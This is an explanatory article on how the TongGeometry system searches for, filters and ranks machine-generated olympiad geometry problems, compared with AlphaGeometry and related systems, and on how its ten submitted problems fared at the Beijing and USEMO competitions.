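One figure can also lead to many problems. Once the program has deduced that A, I and D lie on one line, any angle with AI as a side equals the corresponding angle with AD as a side. Many of these equalities also pass the subset test, though they add nothing to the original theorem. Zhang and colleagues found about 109 million configurations with an auxiliary construction, about 71 million of them distinct. The final collection has 6.7 billion problems, or about 95 for each distinct configuration. The number of separate geometric ideas among them must be much smaller, although the preprint gives no estimate.

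### Unnecessary auxiliary constructions

The subset test relies on the recorded proof, and TongGeometry records only the first derivation it finds for each fact. Another derivation might have used fewer points.

Suppose that A, B, P, Q and R all lie on a circle. Any two of the angles APB, AQB and ARB are then equal by a single application of the chord rule. If the program happens to compare APB with ARB and then ARB with AQB, it puts all three angles in one class. It never records the direct comparison between APB and AQB, because they are already in the same class. The recorded proof that APB = AQB goes through R, so R appears to be an auxiliary construction, although the equality can be proved without it.

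Even with breadth-first search, the program may keep a proof that uses more points than necessary, because the search tends to find proofs with few layers first. For example, it finds a three-layer proof with an extra point before a five-layer proof without one, and the program keeps the three-layer proof.

The subset test catches every fact in the database that needs an auxiliary construction, because every derivation of such a fact, including the recorded one, uses an extra point. It also catches some facts that don't need one.

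An extra check has to remove problems whose auxiliary construction is unnecessary. The direct way to do this is to draw the context without the construction and run the deduction again until nothing new follows. If the goal appears, the construction was unnecessary. If it doesn't, the program's rules cannot prove the goal from the context alone, because the second run covers everything they can derive from it.

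The guarantee does not extend to each part of the auxiliary construction. If the goal disappears when J and K are both missing, one of them might still be enough. AlphaGeometry handles this by removing every possible subset of the auxiliary points, repeating the deduction each time and keeping the smallest proof. Trinh and colleagues introduced this procedure because many of their proofs contained auxiliary constructions that contributed nothing, even though their program looked for a minimal set of reasons at each deduction step. Two auxiliary points require at most three further runs, but ten would require up to 1,023. The method tests only the points already in the figure, so it can't rule out that some other point would give a simpler proof.

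Whether an auxiliary construction is necessary also depends on the engine's rules. AlphaGeometry's example is the theorem about a triangle's three altitudes. If H is the point where two altitudes of triangle ABC meet, its proof that AH is perpendicular to BC uses two auxiliary points, D and E. Newclid later included this theorem among its rules, and an engine with that rule proves the fact in one step, without D or E.

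Human contestants can also use methods outside the program's rules. The theorem about the median has a short proof by trigonometry that needs neither J nor K. Since AH = AG, comparing the areas of triangles AHI and AGI shows that HI : IG equals sin BAI : sin CAI. Since EH = EG, comparing triangles EHI and EGI shows that the same ratio equals sin B : sin C, which is AC : AB by the law of sines. Therefore AB × sin BAI = AC × sin CAI, so the line AI divides ABC into two triangles of equal area and passes through the midpoint of BC. None of the nine kinds of fact in the printed proofs can express a sine, so a program restricted to them needs a different proof.

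A problem may also contain an unnecessary condition even when every point is necessary. In a translated version of Problem 1 from the 2004 IMO, a point O is the midpoint of BC. Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry's proof never used this condition, and that the conclusion still holds when O is somewhere else. The subset test can't detect this because it compares whole actions. The figure needs O, so the action that draws O as the midpoint stays in the context even if the proof doesn't use that condition.

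## Steering the search towards promising figures

The subset test can find a problem only if the figure contains something worth proving, and most figures don't. Suppose a program has drawn ten points and marks the place where two of the lines through them cross. The new point lies on both lines by construction, and usually nothing else connects it to the rest of the figure. It becomes interesting if it also lies on a third line, or on a circle, that the program did not use to draw it, but this seldom happens when the program chooses what to draw at random.

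AlphaGeometry's training data shows what random drawing produces on a large scale. Trinh and colleagues deliberately used no problems written by people. Their program drew nearly a billion figures, giving every eligible construction the same chance of being chosen. It rediscovered some fairly complex theorems, partly because it had single commands for drawing a centroid or an excentre. But only about one proof in 2,000 was longer than the program's average proof for the IMO test problems, and most of the figures lacked the symmetry of problems that people write. The data contained none of the 30 IMO problems, though it did contain nearly 20 of the 231 mostly easier problems in another collection.

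Trinh and colleagues point out that data not shaped by human taste covers a wider range of figures. This helps a solver, which has to handle any problem it is given. But a proposer has to please human reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues think this typically requires some form of symmetry.

Random search works much better when the starting figure is already good. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, started from the same 30 IMO problems, added auxiliary points at random and reran their deduction engine after each attempt. This solved 25 problems, as many as Trinh and colleagues reported for AlphaGeometry with its language model. The problem setters had already chosen figures full of coincidences, so a random point had a fair chance of hitting one. Duan and colleagues then favoured points that lie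 on an extra line or circle, which a program can check from the coordinates, and solved 28. TongGeometry starts from a bare triangle, so it has to find a good figure first.

### Drawing both sides at once

TongGeometry uses a symmetry map to perform every action together with its mirror image. When the program draws the foot of the altitude from B, it also draws the foot of the altitude from C. With rotational symmetry, it draws the one from A as well.

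The triangle can still have three different sides, because the symmetry is in the instructions. The earlier figure has altitude feet D, E and F and orthocentre H. O is the centre of the circle through B, C and H, and N is the centre of the circle through D, E and F. If B and C swap names, E and F swap too, but A, D, H, O and N stay as they are, and N is still the midpoint of AO.

A short calculation proves this fact and also shows its rotational version. It uses coordinates with the origin at the centre of the circle through A, B and C, where a, b and c are the positions of the three corners.

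- The altitudes meet at H = a + b + c, a standard result.
- The point b + c is as far from B as c is from the origin, as far from C as b is, and as far from H as a is. These three distances are equal because A, B and C lie on a circle around the origin. So O = b + c.
- The circle through D, E and F is the nine-point circle, whose centre is known to lie halfway between the origin and H. So N = (a + b + c) / 2.
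- The midpoint of AO is (a + b + c) / 2 as well, which is N.

Swapping A, B and C does not change the last expression. N is therefore also the midpoint of the segment from B to the centre of the circle through A, C and H, and of the corresponding segment from C, so all three segments pass through N. TongGeometry found this version too, though olympiad geometers already knew it.

If a program has 100 options at each step and has just drawn one point of a pair, a random choice completes the pair one time in 100. The chance of completing five pairs in a row is therefore one in ten billion. The symmetry map always completes the pair, so five decisions draw all ten points.

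The search drops figures whose symmetry exceeds a cut-off, because they would leave a contestant little to discover. In a triangle with AB = AC, for example, the line from A to the midpoint of BC is perpendicular to BC, and folding the triangle along this line proves that and much else at once.

Many good problems have no symmetry. The junior olympiad problem about the circle through A, F and P, for example, uses the altitude from C without a matching point on the altitude from B. A symmetric search can still find such problems, because tracing a proof backwards keeps only the actions needed for the fact and its proof. If those actions all belong to one side of the figure, their mirror images don't appear in the problem statement.

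### Learning from 196 past problems

Symmetry narrows the choice of actions, but many remain. To guide the search further, Zhang and colleagues used statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems. The problems come from various competitions, and the researchers later took a test set from the same pool. In the preprint, they call these numbers "guiding statistics" but do not give the formula for them. In December 2025, the month before the journal article appeared, Duan and colleagues wrote that the system's technical details were still unavailable.

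Once a past problem is written as a construction sequence, each step shows what a human author chose to draw at that stage. A program can count how often each type of action occurs and choose its own actions in the same proportions.

Even a crude form of this guidance makes a large difference. A program that gave every midpoint, circle and crossing available among ten points the same chance would choose a crossing 79% of the time and a midpoint 6% of the time, because there are more crossings. If past problems used the three types equally often, a program that followed them would first choose a type, each with a one-in-three chance, and then choose the points. With a more detailed record, the program could also take the previous steps into account. After an incentre, for example, an author may well draw the points where the incircle touches the sides.

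A pool of 196 problems limits how detailed the record can be. If each problem took ten steps, the pool would contain about 2,000 steps, enough to show that midpoints are common, but most combinations of three or four successive steps would appear once or never. A program that copied the frequencies exactly would never try an action missing from the record, so it needs some chance of choosing one.

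In the journal article, the researchers warn that their statistics may confine the search to what people already find elegant. For a program that submits problems to competitions, this is partly an advantage, since people with the same taste will judge them. But competitions also want problems that nobody has seen. In 2023, the IMO leaders rejected many shortlisted problems as too similar to known ones. A search that follows the habits of past authors is more likely to reproduce their problems.

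The Chinese technology company ByteDance built its own geometry system, Seed-Geometry, on TongGeometry's design. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that this system also guided its search with statistics, taken from more than 20 years of olympiad problems. *GenesisGeo* (2025) describes a different method, in which the generator first draws a backbone and then extends it with new lines and circles and the points where they cross. This favours places where coincidences can occur.

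### Returning to good figures

If every path starts from the triangle, a single path has to get every step right by chance. Suppose one path in 10,000 reaches a particular good figure, and one continuation in 1,000 from that figure leads to a good problem. A program that started afresh every time would need ten million attempts on average. If it saved the figure when it first appeared, it would need about 10,000 attempts to find the figure and another 1,000 to get from there to a good problem.

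TongGeometry saves such figures in a *replay buffer*, a store of promising half-built figures from which the search can restart. To decide which figures are promising, it scores the facts in them:

| Fact | Score |
|---|---|
| Points on one line | 8 |
| Points on one circle | 4 |
| Similar triangles | 2 |
| Equal segments | 1 |

Points that share a line therefore count as much as eight pairs of equal segments. This seems reasonable, because equal segments arise easily. Every midpoint creates a pair, and so do any two points on a circle whose centre is in the figure.

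A high score does not guarantee an interesting figure. For example, a program could repeatedly extend a segment by its own length, which would put many points on one line without creating anything to prove. The score is useful only to the extent that it excludes facts that hold by construction, or that the other steering methods keep the program away from such figures.

The buffer also has an overlap filter, which keeps out figures that share too much with those already there. Adding a point to a figure never removes a fact, so every figure built from a high-scoring one scores at least as high. Without the filter, hundreds of versions of one figure could soon fill the buffer.

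One of the figures in the buffer contains the mixtilinear incircle. This circle touches two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, and touches the triangle's circumcircle from the inside at a point T. The triangle's incentre I lies halfway between the two points where the circle touches the sides. The lines from T through these two points meet the circumcircle again at the midpoints of the arcs AB and AC.

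TongGeometry instead constructs the arc midpoints as the centres of the circles through A, B and I and through A, C and I. Olympiad geometers call the fact that these points coincide the incentre/excentre lemma. To prove it for the second circle, let the line BI meet the circumcircle again at M, and also write A, B and C for the triangle's angles.

- BI cuts the angle at B in half, so M is the midpoint of the arc AC. Hence MA = MC.
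- The angle MAC equals the angle MBC, which is B/2, because both stand on the chord MC. The angle CAI is A/2. Together they make the angle MAI equal to A/2 + B/2.
- The angle MIA is an exterior angle of the triangle ABI, so it is also A/2 + B/2.
- The triangle MAI therefore has equal angles at A and I, which makes MA = MI. M is equally far from A, C and I, so it is the centre of the circle through them.

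So a point that the program drew as the centre of one circle also lies on another circle and on the line BI. The buffer's scores reward such extra relations.

The preprint reports that a coach of the American team acclaimed this as the "richest configuration". The coach is Evan Chen, and his own wording was a little more cautious. Writing on his blog as vEnhance (2015), in *The Mixtilinear Incircle*, he called it "one of the richest configurations I have seen". He traces several contest problems to it:

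- A problem from the 1978 IMO is the special case with AB = AC of the fact that I lies on the line between the two touching points.
- A 2002 problem from Iran asks for a proof that the line TI passes through the midpoint of the arc BAC.
- Problem 5 of the 2012 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad is essentially about the line AT. Its mirror image in the bisector of the angle at A passes through the point where the excircle opposite A touches BC.

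Chen also asked a class of olympiad students to find as many coincidences in the figure as they could. One student found a property that was new to Chen, who had discovered another while preparing the lesson. A program that restarts from such a figure many times will probably find more.

The buffer contained this figure, which is some evidence that its scores agree with expert taste. But the researchers chose the example, and the statistics from past problems may have helped the program reach it. The preprint does not report a search with the buffer, the symmetry map or the statistics switched off, so readers cannot tell from it how much each contributes.

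### What thirty days of searching produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days. They call a route through the tree of figures a *path*, and each figure along it a *state*.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Paths followed | 170,883,417 |
| Distinct paths | 143,379,886 |
| Distinct states | 1,851,166,755 |
| Configurations that need an auxiliary construction | 109,157,477 |
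| Distinct configurations | 70,703,508 |
| Problems after filtering | 6,688,310,403 |
| Problems with symmetry | 4,096,680,574 |

The run used about 7.5 million core-hours, or about 15 core-seconds per distinct state, so mistakes in steering waste a lot of computing time. On average, the program reached about 13 new states per distinct path and found 0.76 configurations, or one for every 17 states.

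About 16% of the paths repeated earlier ones, and 35% of the configurations were repeats even though they came from distinct paths. Different figures can contain the same configuration. For example, two paths might both include the figure of the median and the incircle, but each add a different irrelevant point. Tracing the proof backwards removes those points and leaves the same context and auxiliary construction.

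The program finds an average of about 95 goals for each distinct configuration, so the total of 6.69 billion problems mainly reflects how many facts it extracts from a figure. Symmetry can raise the total further. In the figure with three altitudes, swapping the names B and C turns any claim about E into a claim about F, and if the filter keeps both, the same idea is counted twice. About 61% of the problems are symmetric.

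The 70.7 million configurations are the better measure of the collection's variety, though some of them differ only in small ways. Even the 1.85 billion states make up at most about one in 5 × 10⁴⁶ of the estimated 10⁵⁶ mirror-symmetric figures.

### The comparison with AlphaGeometry

According to the preprint's abstract, TongGeometry found its 6.7 billion theorems "within the same computational budget" as AlphaGeometry. The processor time supports this. AlphaGeometry's data came from 100,000 processors running for 72 hours, or 7.2 million processor-hours, which is 4% less than TongGeometry used, though the processors may have differed in speed.

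AlphaGeometry obtained about 500 million examples with this budget. Removing repeats left 100 million, of which nine million needed an auxiliary construction. TongGeometry's 6.69 billion problems are about 740 times as many as those nine million.

This ratio depends heavily on how each system's output is counted. AlphaGeometry produced about one example for every two figures it sampled, while TongGeometry kept about 95 goals for each configuration. Comparing the number of configurations avoids this difference. Each of AlphaGeometry's nine million examples has a single context and auxiliary construction, so they contain at most nine million configurations. TongGeometry has 70.7 million, nearly eight times as many. The actual ratio could be higher, since several of AlphaGeometry's examples may share a configuration.

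Even an eightfold advantage reflects more than the steering. TongGeometry also has a different deduction engine, and its canonical form keeps it from drawing the same figure in several orders. AlphaGeometry used part of its computation to remove unnecessary auxiliary points, which gave it fewer problems but more reliable auxiliary constructions.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that a newer engine cut the average running time on 25 hard IMO problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. DeepMind's researchers say a faster engine lets them generate more data and filter it more strictly, and they trained the new system on a more diverse dataset about ten times as large as before.

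ByteDance's researchers rewrote the kind of deduction engine TongGeometry uses in C++ and made it roughly 100 times faster. Their search for problems became only eight times as efficient, so deduction was probably not the only bottleneck. The search found more than 230 million distinct problems in a little over seven days.

That total and TongGeometry's 6.69 billion probably count different things. TongGeometry produced about 223 million problems a day, counting every goal separately. ByteDance's researchers produced at most 33 million a day, even though their search was more efficient. If they had also counted every goal separately, that gap would be hard to explain unless they used many fewer processors. They also trained their language model on pairs of a context and an auxiliary construction, without a goal. One of their "problems" is therefore probably closer to one of TongGeometry's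 70.7 million configurations.

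## How good problems are picked out of billions

Reading 6.7 billion problems at one a minute would take about 12,700 years. Zhang and colleagues needed only ten problems for two competitions, so they had a program rank the candidates before anyone looked at them. A program can rank problems only by features it can count, such as construction steps and links in a proof, but competition reviewers also care about qualities that are much harder to measure this way.

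### What reviewers look for

An olympiad geometry problem should have a short statement. Chen remarks that most are fairly simple and involve no more than a handful of points. The problem should also use natural objects, such as altitudes and incircles, and combine them in a way that makes sense to the reader. One of the team's proposals to the Beijing contest is weak in this respect. It reflects A in the foot of the altitude from A, reflects the result in C, and draws the circle through A, C and the new point. Each step is legitimate, but a reviewer may well see no reason to draw this figure.

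Problems should also be new. USEMO asks authors to name everyone who has seen the problem and every contest that has received it. This can expose a leak, but reviewers still rely on their memory of past problems to notice when someone else had the same idea years ago.

A problem's difficulty has to suit its position on the exam. The three problems on each day of the IMO usually get harder in order, and Chen asks his reviewers to rate each proposal at one of these three levels or between two of them. USEMO is almost always short of easy problems. It also prefers problems with short solutions, because marking is a bottleneck.

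Finally, a problem should be hard to solve by routine calculation. A contestant can place a triangle on coordinate axes and turn the question into algebra, which takes patience but little insight into the figure. In *Imperative statements in geometry don’t matter*, Chen mentions friends who are very bad at classical geometry but so good at computation that they get away with using coordinates. In an online discussion of computers and the IMO, Olšák (2019) argued that the jury should try to prevent any one method that humans can carry out from solving a large share of the geometry problems.

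Chen's reviewers also rate each problem's quality, and he converts the ratings into numbers: unsuitable (−0.75), mediocre (−0.5), acceptable (0), nice (1) and excellent (1.5). A problem that half the reviewers call excellent and half call unsuitable averages 0.375, ahead of one that everybody finds acceptable. Chen warns against relying too much on these numbers, which vary a lot between reviewers, and gives more weight to the written comments. Even the most attractive problems may not make a good exam together, because an exam also needs a balance of subjects and difficulty levels.

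### What the program counts

TongGeometry's scoring rules were inspired by GeoGen, an earlier problem generator, and GeoGen's author, Patrik Bak, helped the team design them. The rules use four measures:

- The proof trace length is the number of links in the recorded chain of deductions. It serves as a measure of difficulty.
- The number of context actions is a rough measure of how long the statement will be.
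- The number of new facts per auxiliary action shows how much the database gains from the auxiliary construction.
- The program prefers self-symmetric goals, which stay the same when the two sides of the figure swap places.

In the problem about the median and the incircle, for example, the context has six actions and the auxiliary construction has two, which draw J and K. If J and K added 60 facts to the database, the third measure would be 30. The goal, that A, I and D lie on one line, is self-symmetric because swapping B and C also swaps G and H but leaves A, I and D where they are.

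The third measure can be interpreted in two ways. An auxiliary point that produces many new facts can make a solution satisfying, because one idea makes sense of the whole figure. But such a point often lies on several lines and circles, which makes it easier to find. Duan and colleagues' solver favours points of this kind.

None of the measures tests whether a problem is new or hard to solve by calculation. The team's first proposal to the Beijing contest, the earlier example of proving that N is the midpoint of AO, has a context of only six actions and a self-symmetric goal. But Zhang and colleagues describe it as a known lemma, and the short coordinate calculation in the previous section proves it. A program could screen out problems that are easy to solve by calculation, for example by running Wu's method and rejecting any that it proves quickly.

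The researchers haven't published the weights of the four measures, so readers can't tell whether a proof twice as long makes up for a context twice as long. They also haven't published the minimum score a problem needed for human review, which means nobody else can repeat the selection exactly.

### What the filters remove

Filters discard some problems whatever their score. One of them removes certain kinds of goal.

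The median problem shows why this is useful. Its theorem also yields roundabout versions, such as the equality of angles BAI and BAD. Their proofs are at least one step longer, so a score that increases with proof length would rank them above the original theorem.

None of the ten problems that the team submitted has equal angles, equal ratios or similar triangles as its goal, although such facts appear throughout the system's proofs. Either the filters or the people who made the final choice removed these goals. Four of the problems require a proof that points lie on a circle, or the condition under which they do. Three require a proof that two lengths are equal, and the other three concern a midpoint, a parallelogram and a pair of parallel lines.

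Another filter removes contexts of more than 24 actions. This limit is generous, since the first Beijing proposal needed six actions and the one that reached the exam needed eight. The filter removes only extreme cases, so keeping statements short depends mostly on the scores.

The number of actions is also an imperfect guide to how a statement reads. The official statement of Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO names six points besides the triangle's corners. TongGeometry's version has at least ten, because it also needs E, F, e and f. Ranking by context actions puts such a problem at a disadvantage, even though its human author found a shorter way to describe it.

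### Does a longer proof mean a harder problem?

To support their use of proof trace length, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the difficulty of IMO problems. The length is typically below 300 for easy problems, up to 500 for medium ones and up to 1,500 for hard ones.

These ranges overlap. A trace length of 1,000 suggests a hard problem, but a length of 400 could mean a medium or hard one, and 250 could mean any of the three levels. The measure is therefore better at finding hard problems than the easy ones USEMO usually lacks.

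The length also depends on which proof the program records, so a change that makes no difference to a contestant can change the score. The two printed proofs of the 2024 IMO problem draw the same auxiliary point with different commands, but one has 33 numbered lines and the other has 46, or 39% more. Both take many other facts as known, so the complete traces are longer and the relative difference between them may be smaller.

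Breadth-first search can also make the program overrate a problem's difficulty, because a proof with few layers can still contain many deductions. For example, the program might record a three-layer proof with 40 deductions and miss a five-layer proof with ten.

Different rules would also change the lengths. Newclid can apply the theorem about a triangle's three altitudes in one step, while AlphaGeometry needs an auxiliary construction to prove it. The boundaries at 300 and 500 therefore apply only to TongGeometry's engine, and the researchers would have to remeasure them after adding a rule.

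Even the length of the shortest proof would be an uncertain guide to difficulty. An angle chase through ten circles can be long without being hard if each step suggests the next. The junior olympiad problem about CX = CY has a short proof, but the contestant has to think of Q first. Trace length counts the steps of the finished proof and doesn't measure how hard Q was to find. Requiring an auxiliary construction helps because it excludes problems that the engine can solve without adding anything, but it doesn't distinguish an obvious auxiliary point from a surprising one.

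The comparison with IMO problems has another weakness. Committees had already removed the tedious problems from that sample, so a long proof among the rest is more likely to reflect real difficulty. Nobody has filtered TongGeometry's collection this way, so a long trace there may only reflect many routine steps. The best test would be to give contestants generated problems of different trace lengths and compare their results.

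Comparing trace lengths with finer difficulty ratings of past problems would also help. Chen has published an index that rates many of these problems from 0 to 50 in steps of five. The ratings are one expert's opinion, but they would show whether longer traces go with harder problems within each of the three broad levels.

Preferring long proofs can also conflict with USEMO's preference for solutions that are short and easy to mark. A person may find a much shorter solution than the program's, so a long trace doesn't rule a problem out. Length alone is also a poor measure of how easy a proof is to read. Quaresma and Graziani (2023), in *Measuring the Readability of Geometric Proofs*, discuss the limitations of two earlier readability criteria for machine proofs in geometry and propose a new one.

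### The claim about aesthetic value

When the journal article appeared, its first author, Chi Zhang, told China Daily that a geometric statement has "aesthetic value" as an olympiad problem when it is far harder to prove than to construct. He said this principle lets TongGeometry find problems that meet the aesthetic standards of human mathematicians. Yang reports the same remarks in Chinese.

The principle amounts to comparing two of the four measures, proof trace length and the number of context actions. It describes something people enjoy about olympiad geometry, where a statement of two or three lines that takes an afternoon to prove is more appealing than one that takes as long to draw as to solve.

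Some evidence from outside geometry also supports it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested a similar ratio on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. He compared ordinary theorems with those that mathematicians had singled out by marking them as a main result of a file, putting them on a list of notable theorems, or naming them. The table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one from the same field. Guessing would give 50%.

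| Method | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features known when the theorem is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model that reads the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features and the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

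The ratio is the weakest method in the table, but it does clearly better than guessing, so Chi Zhang's principle captures part of what mathematicians value. Gangloff gives simple counterexamples to the principle. Some short statements take pages of routine calculation to prove, whereas Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes.

Another of his experiments is closer to TongGeometry's task. He took 1,467 singled-out theorems and had a language model write duller versions of them, such as special cases and weaker statements. Ranking by features of the theorem and its proof put the original first in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing, and even this advantage largely disappeared with kinds of variation new to the method. TongGeometry has to make a similar choice among the many goals of one configuration. These goals share the same context and auxiliary construction,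 so only trace length and symmetry can distinguish them.

However, Mathlib is a library, so its theorems should be useful in other proofs, whereas a competition problem should be rewarding to think about for an hour or two.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with experience of university mathematics to rate problems from American school contests for interest and difficulty. For the average participant, difficulty accounted for only 47% of the variation in interest. The problems included "What is 28 + 13?", which is both easy and dull, so the link may be even weaker among genuine contest problems. In ratings by language models built for reasoning, difficulty accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in interest. Mishra and colleagues recommend against using difficulty as a substitute for interest.

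The participants were not olympiad reviewers, who might care more about difficulty. But the result gives reason to doubt that a program can recognise a beautiful problem by how hard its proof is and how simple its figure is. Chi Zhang's principle also leaves out novelty, natural objects and resistance to calculation. It works better as a way to discard poor candidates than as a definition of beauty.

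### Other ways to measure interest

Researchers in automated reasoning have looked for such a definition for decades. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti, 2024) lists eight measures from earlier work. Two are similar to measures TongGeometry uses. "Obviousness" is the number of deductions behind a statement, and "weight" is the number of symbols in it. Others have no counterpart among TongGeometry's four, such as "surprisingness", which measures new relationships between concepts, and "usefulness", which measures how much a theorem has contributed to proofs of other interesting theorems.

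Quaresma and colleagues call these measures speculative because nobody had checked them against the views of a large group of experts. They planned to do so with surveys. Mathematicians and teachers would first name geometry theorems they found interesting or uninteresting and explain why. A different group would then judge how much each characteristic identified from those answers mattered.

The same paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible theorem-producing program, whether it produces interesting theorems. Quaresma and colleagues conclude that finding interesting theorems is at best a task for rules of thumb, but the proof only rules out a universal test for programs. A program can still apply a fixed definition of "interesting" to one theorem at a time. The practical obstacle is that experts haven't agreed on a definition.

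*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes a measure closer to Chi Zhang's idea. A theorem is efficient if its statement is simple and citing it avoids a complicated proof. A proof's complexity is the total length of its statements. The measure should use the simplest proof, but no program can find that in general, so the result depends on which proofs the search covers. This limitation is greater in TongGeometry because it keeps the first proof it finds.

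Efficiency also measures how useful a theorem is as a tool. This suits research, where a good theorem saves work later. A competition problem doesn't have to be useful for proving other results, and one that is too useful may already be in the textbooks.

### The two students who read the candidates

People made the final selection. During the initial phase of the search, before the two submission deadlines, Zhang and colleagues asked Xingjian Liang, a gold medallist at the 2023 IMO, and Jingyu Xie, a student member of the Chinese national team, to examine a batch of candidates by hand. The ten submitted problems were therefore not selected as the best of the final 6.7 billion, most of which the program had probably not yet produced.

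Two such students are well placed to notice qualities that the scores don't measure. They have seen many olympiad problems, so they can recognise an old idea or an unnatural figure, and they can check whether a quick calculation solves a problem. They are less suited to judging easy problems. In *How I Write Math Contest Problems*, trangium observes that easy problems all seem equally straightforward to a writer who can solve hard ones. There are also only two of them, compared with the 10 to 25 volunteers on Chen's panel. The team went on to submit at least one problem that was a known lemma.

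Zhang and colleagues don't report how many problems the students read, how many they rejected or what instructions they had, so it is unknown how much of the filtering was done by the program and how much by the students. As an illustration, suppose the search had produced 100 million problems by then and the students read 1,000 of them to find ten. The program would have removed 99.999% of the problems, and the students 99% of the rest.

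A program makes nearly all of these selections. But many of the problems it removes are near-copies of others or have unsuitable goals, which fixed rules can recognise. Choosing among the remaining candidates is harder because they all score well, and that choice depended on human judgement. Bak's advice also went beyond the design of the scoring rules, since the preprint thanks him for help with "generating good proposals".

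The scores may still have saved the students a great deal of reading, but the published results don't show how much. One test would be to mix high-scoring problems with randomly chosen ones that had passed the same filters, hide the scores and ask the students to rate them all. If they preferred the high-scoring problems, that would show that the four measures had helped with the final choice. Without such a test, the ten problems show only what the program and its expert readers could do together.

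## What happened when the problems reached competitions and students

The Beijing organisers put one of the team's four problems on their 2024 exam. Evan Chen, the director of USEMO, sent two of the other six problems to his reviewers, but neither appeared on the USEMO exam. The table uses the numbering from the preprint's supplement.

| Problem | Starting point of the figure | What to prove | Outcome |
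|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 1 | The three altitudes | A point is the midpoint of a segment | Not used |
| Beijing 2 | The three altitudes | Two lengths are equal | On the exam |
| Beijing 3 | One altitude and a right angle at B | Four points form a parallelogram | Not used |
| Beijing 4 | One altitude and the bisector of the angle at C | Two lines are parallel | Not used |
| USEMO 1 | The incentre and two excentres | Points lie on one circle | Returned |
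| USEMO 2 | The incentre and the centres of two circles through it | Points lie on one circle | Returned |
| USEMO 3 | The incentre and right angles at A and B | Two lengths are equal | Returned |
| USEMO 4 | The incentre and its projection onto AB | Two lengths are equal | Shortlisted |
| USEMO 5 | Two parallelograms that share the triangle's corners | When four points lie on one circle | Shortlisted |
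| USEMO 6 | The midpoint of AB and a right angle at C | Points lie on one circle | Returned |

The ten problems are less varied than one might expect from a search through 1.85 billion figures. All four Beijing problems use an altitude, and four of the six USEMO problems begin with the incentre.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the ten problems to AlphaGeometry, which solved three. It had solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems in its own test set. At that rate, it would solve three or fewer out of ten less than once in 3,000 tries, so the proposals were clearly harder for it than those IMO problems. They may not have been harder than other olympiad problems, because AlphaGeometry solved only 102 of the 225 problems in the TongGeometry team's test set. At that rate, it would solve three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time.

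The result is also weak evidence of how hard the problems are for people. TongGeometry keeps only problems that seem to need an auxiliary construction, which removes the ones that are easiest for such a solver. Students' marks on the Beijing exam would measure difficulty better, but the preprint does not include them.

### The problem on the Beijing exam

Zhang and colleagues reproduce the exam paper, on which their problem is the second of four. In English it reads roughly as follows.

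In an acute triangle ABC, the altitudes AD, BE and CF meet at H. The line through F parallel to AC meets the line BC at G. The circle through C, F and G has centre O and meets the line AC again at P. The line through P parallel to DE meets the line AD at Q. Prove that OD = OQ.

The team's version describes the same figure with different letters. It names the points in the order the program draws them, so the orthocentre is G, the centre of the circle is I and the goal is to prove that IF = IK. The exam uses the customary letters H and O for the orthocentre and the centre. The organisers also swapped the roles of A and C and printed a diagram. They didn't change the mathematics, and even kept the mention of the orthocentre, which they could have cut because neither version uses it again.

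A numerical example helps in following the construction. If A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), then:

- The feet of the altitudes are D = (1, 0), E = (2, 2) and F = (0.4, 1.2).
- The parallel through F gives G = (1.6, 0), and the circle through C, F and G has its centre at O = (2.8, 2.4).
- The circle meets the line AC again at P = (0.4, 3.6), which is beyond A.
- The parallel to DE through P gives Q = (1, 4.8).

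The distances OD and OQ are both 3.

Zhang and colleagues do not print the program's proof, but one auxiliary point is enough for a proof. Let X be the point on the circle for which CX is a diameter, with midpoint O. In the example, X = (1.6, 4.8).

- The angle CFX is a right angle because it stands on a diameter. CF is an altitude, so the line through F at right angles to it is AB, and X lies on AB.
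- The angle CPX is a right angle for the same reason. XP is therefore perpendicular to AC, which makes it parallel to the altitude BE.
- Now rescale the triangle ABE from A until B lands on X. If X is beyond A, as in the example, this also turns the triangle through half a circle. Since XP is parallel to BE, E lands on P.
- Apply the same rescaling to D. It stays on the line AD, and the line DE becomes the parallel through P, which is PQ. So D lands on Q.
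- Rescaling keeps directions, so XQ is parallel to BD, which is part of BC. X and Q are therefore equally high above BC.
- O is halfway between C and X, so it is half as high as X and Q. That puts it level with the midpoint of DQ. Since DQ is perpendicular to BC, O is equally far from D and Q.

If AB = BC, points X, P and Q all coincide with A, and the claim becomes OD = OA. This holds because angle ADC is a right angle, which puts D on the circle with diameter AC.

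This is a pleasant solution for a competition, because the point X is not in the statement and the rest takes only a few lines once a contestant has drawn it. But the proof never uses the condition that FG is parallel to AC. Almost any other point on the line BC can replace G. If G moves to (2, 0) in the example, O moves to (3, 3) and Q to (1, 6), and OD and OQ are both √13. As with the midpoint condition in the 2004 IMO problem, the subset test can't detect that the condition is unnecessary. The exam setters kept it too. The problem is still true with the condition, but a contestant may spend time trying to use it, and the version with an arbitrary point G is a better theorem.

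The problem can also be solved by routine calculation, with D at the origin, A at (0, a), B at (−b, 0), C at (c, 0) and G at (g, 0). The height of O is then a(b + g)/2b and the height of Q is a(b + g)/b. O is half as high as Q, so it is again level with the midpoint of DQ. This method doesn't require the contestant to think of X.

### Where the exam stands in the route to the national team

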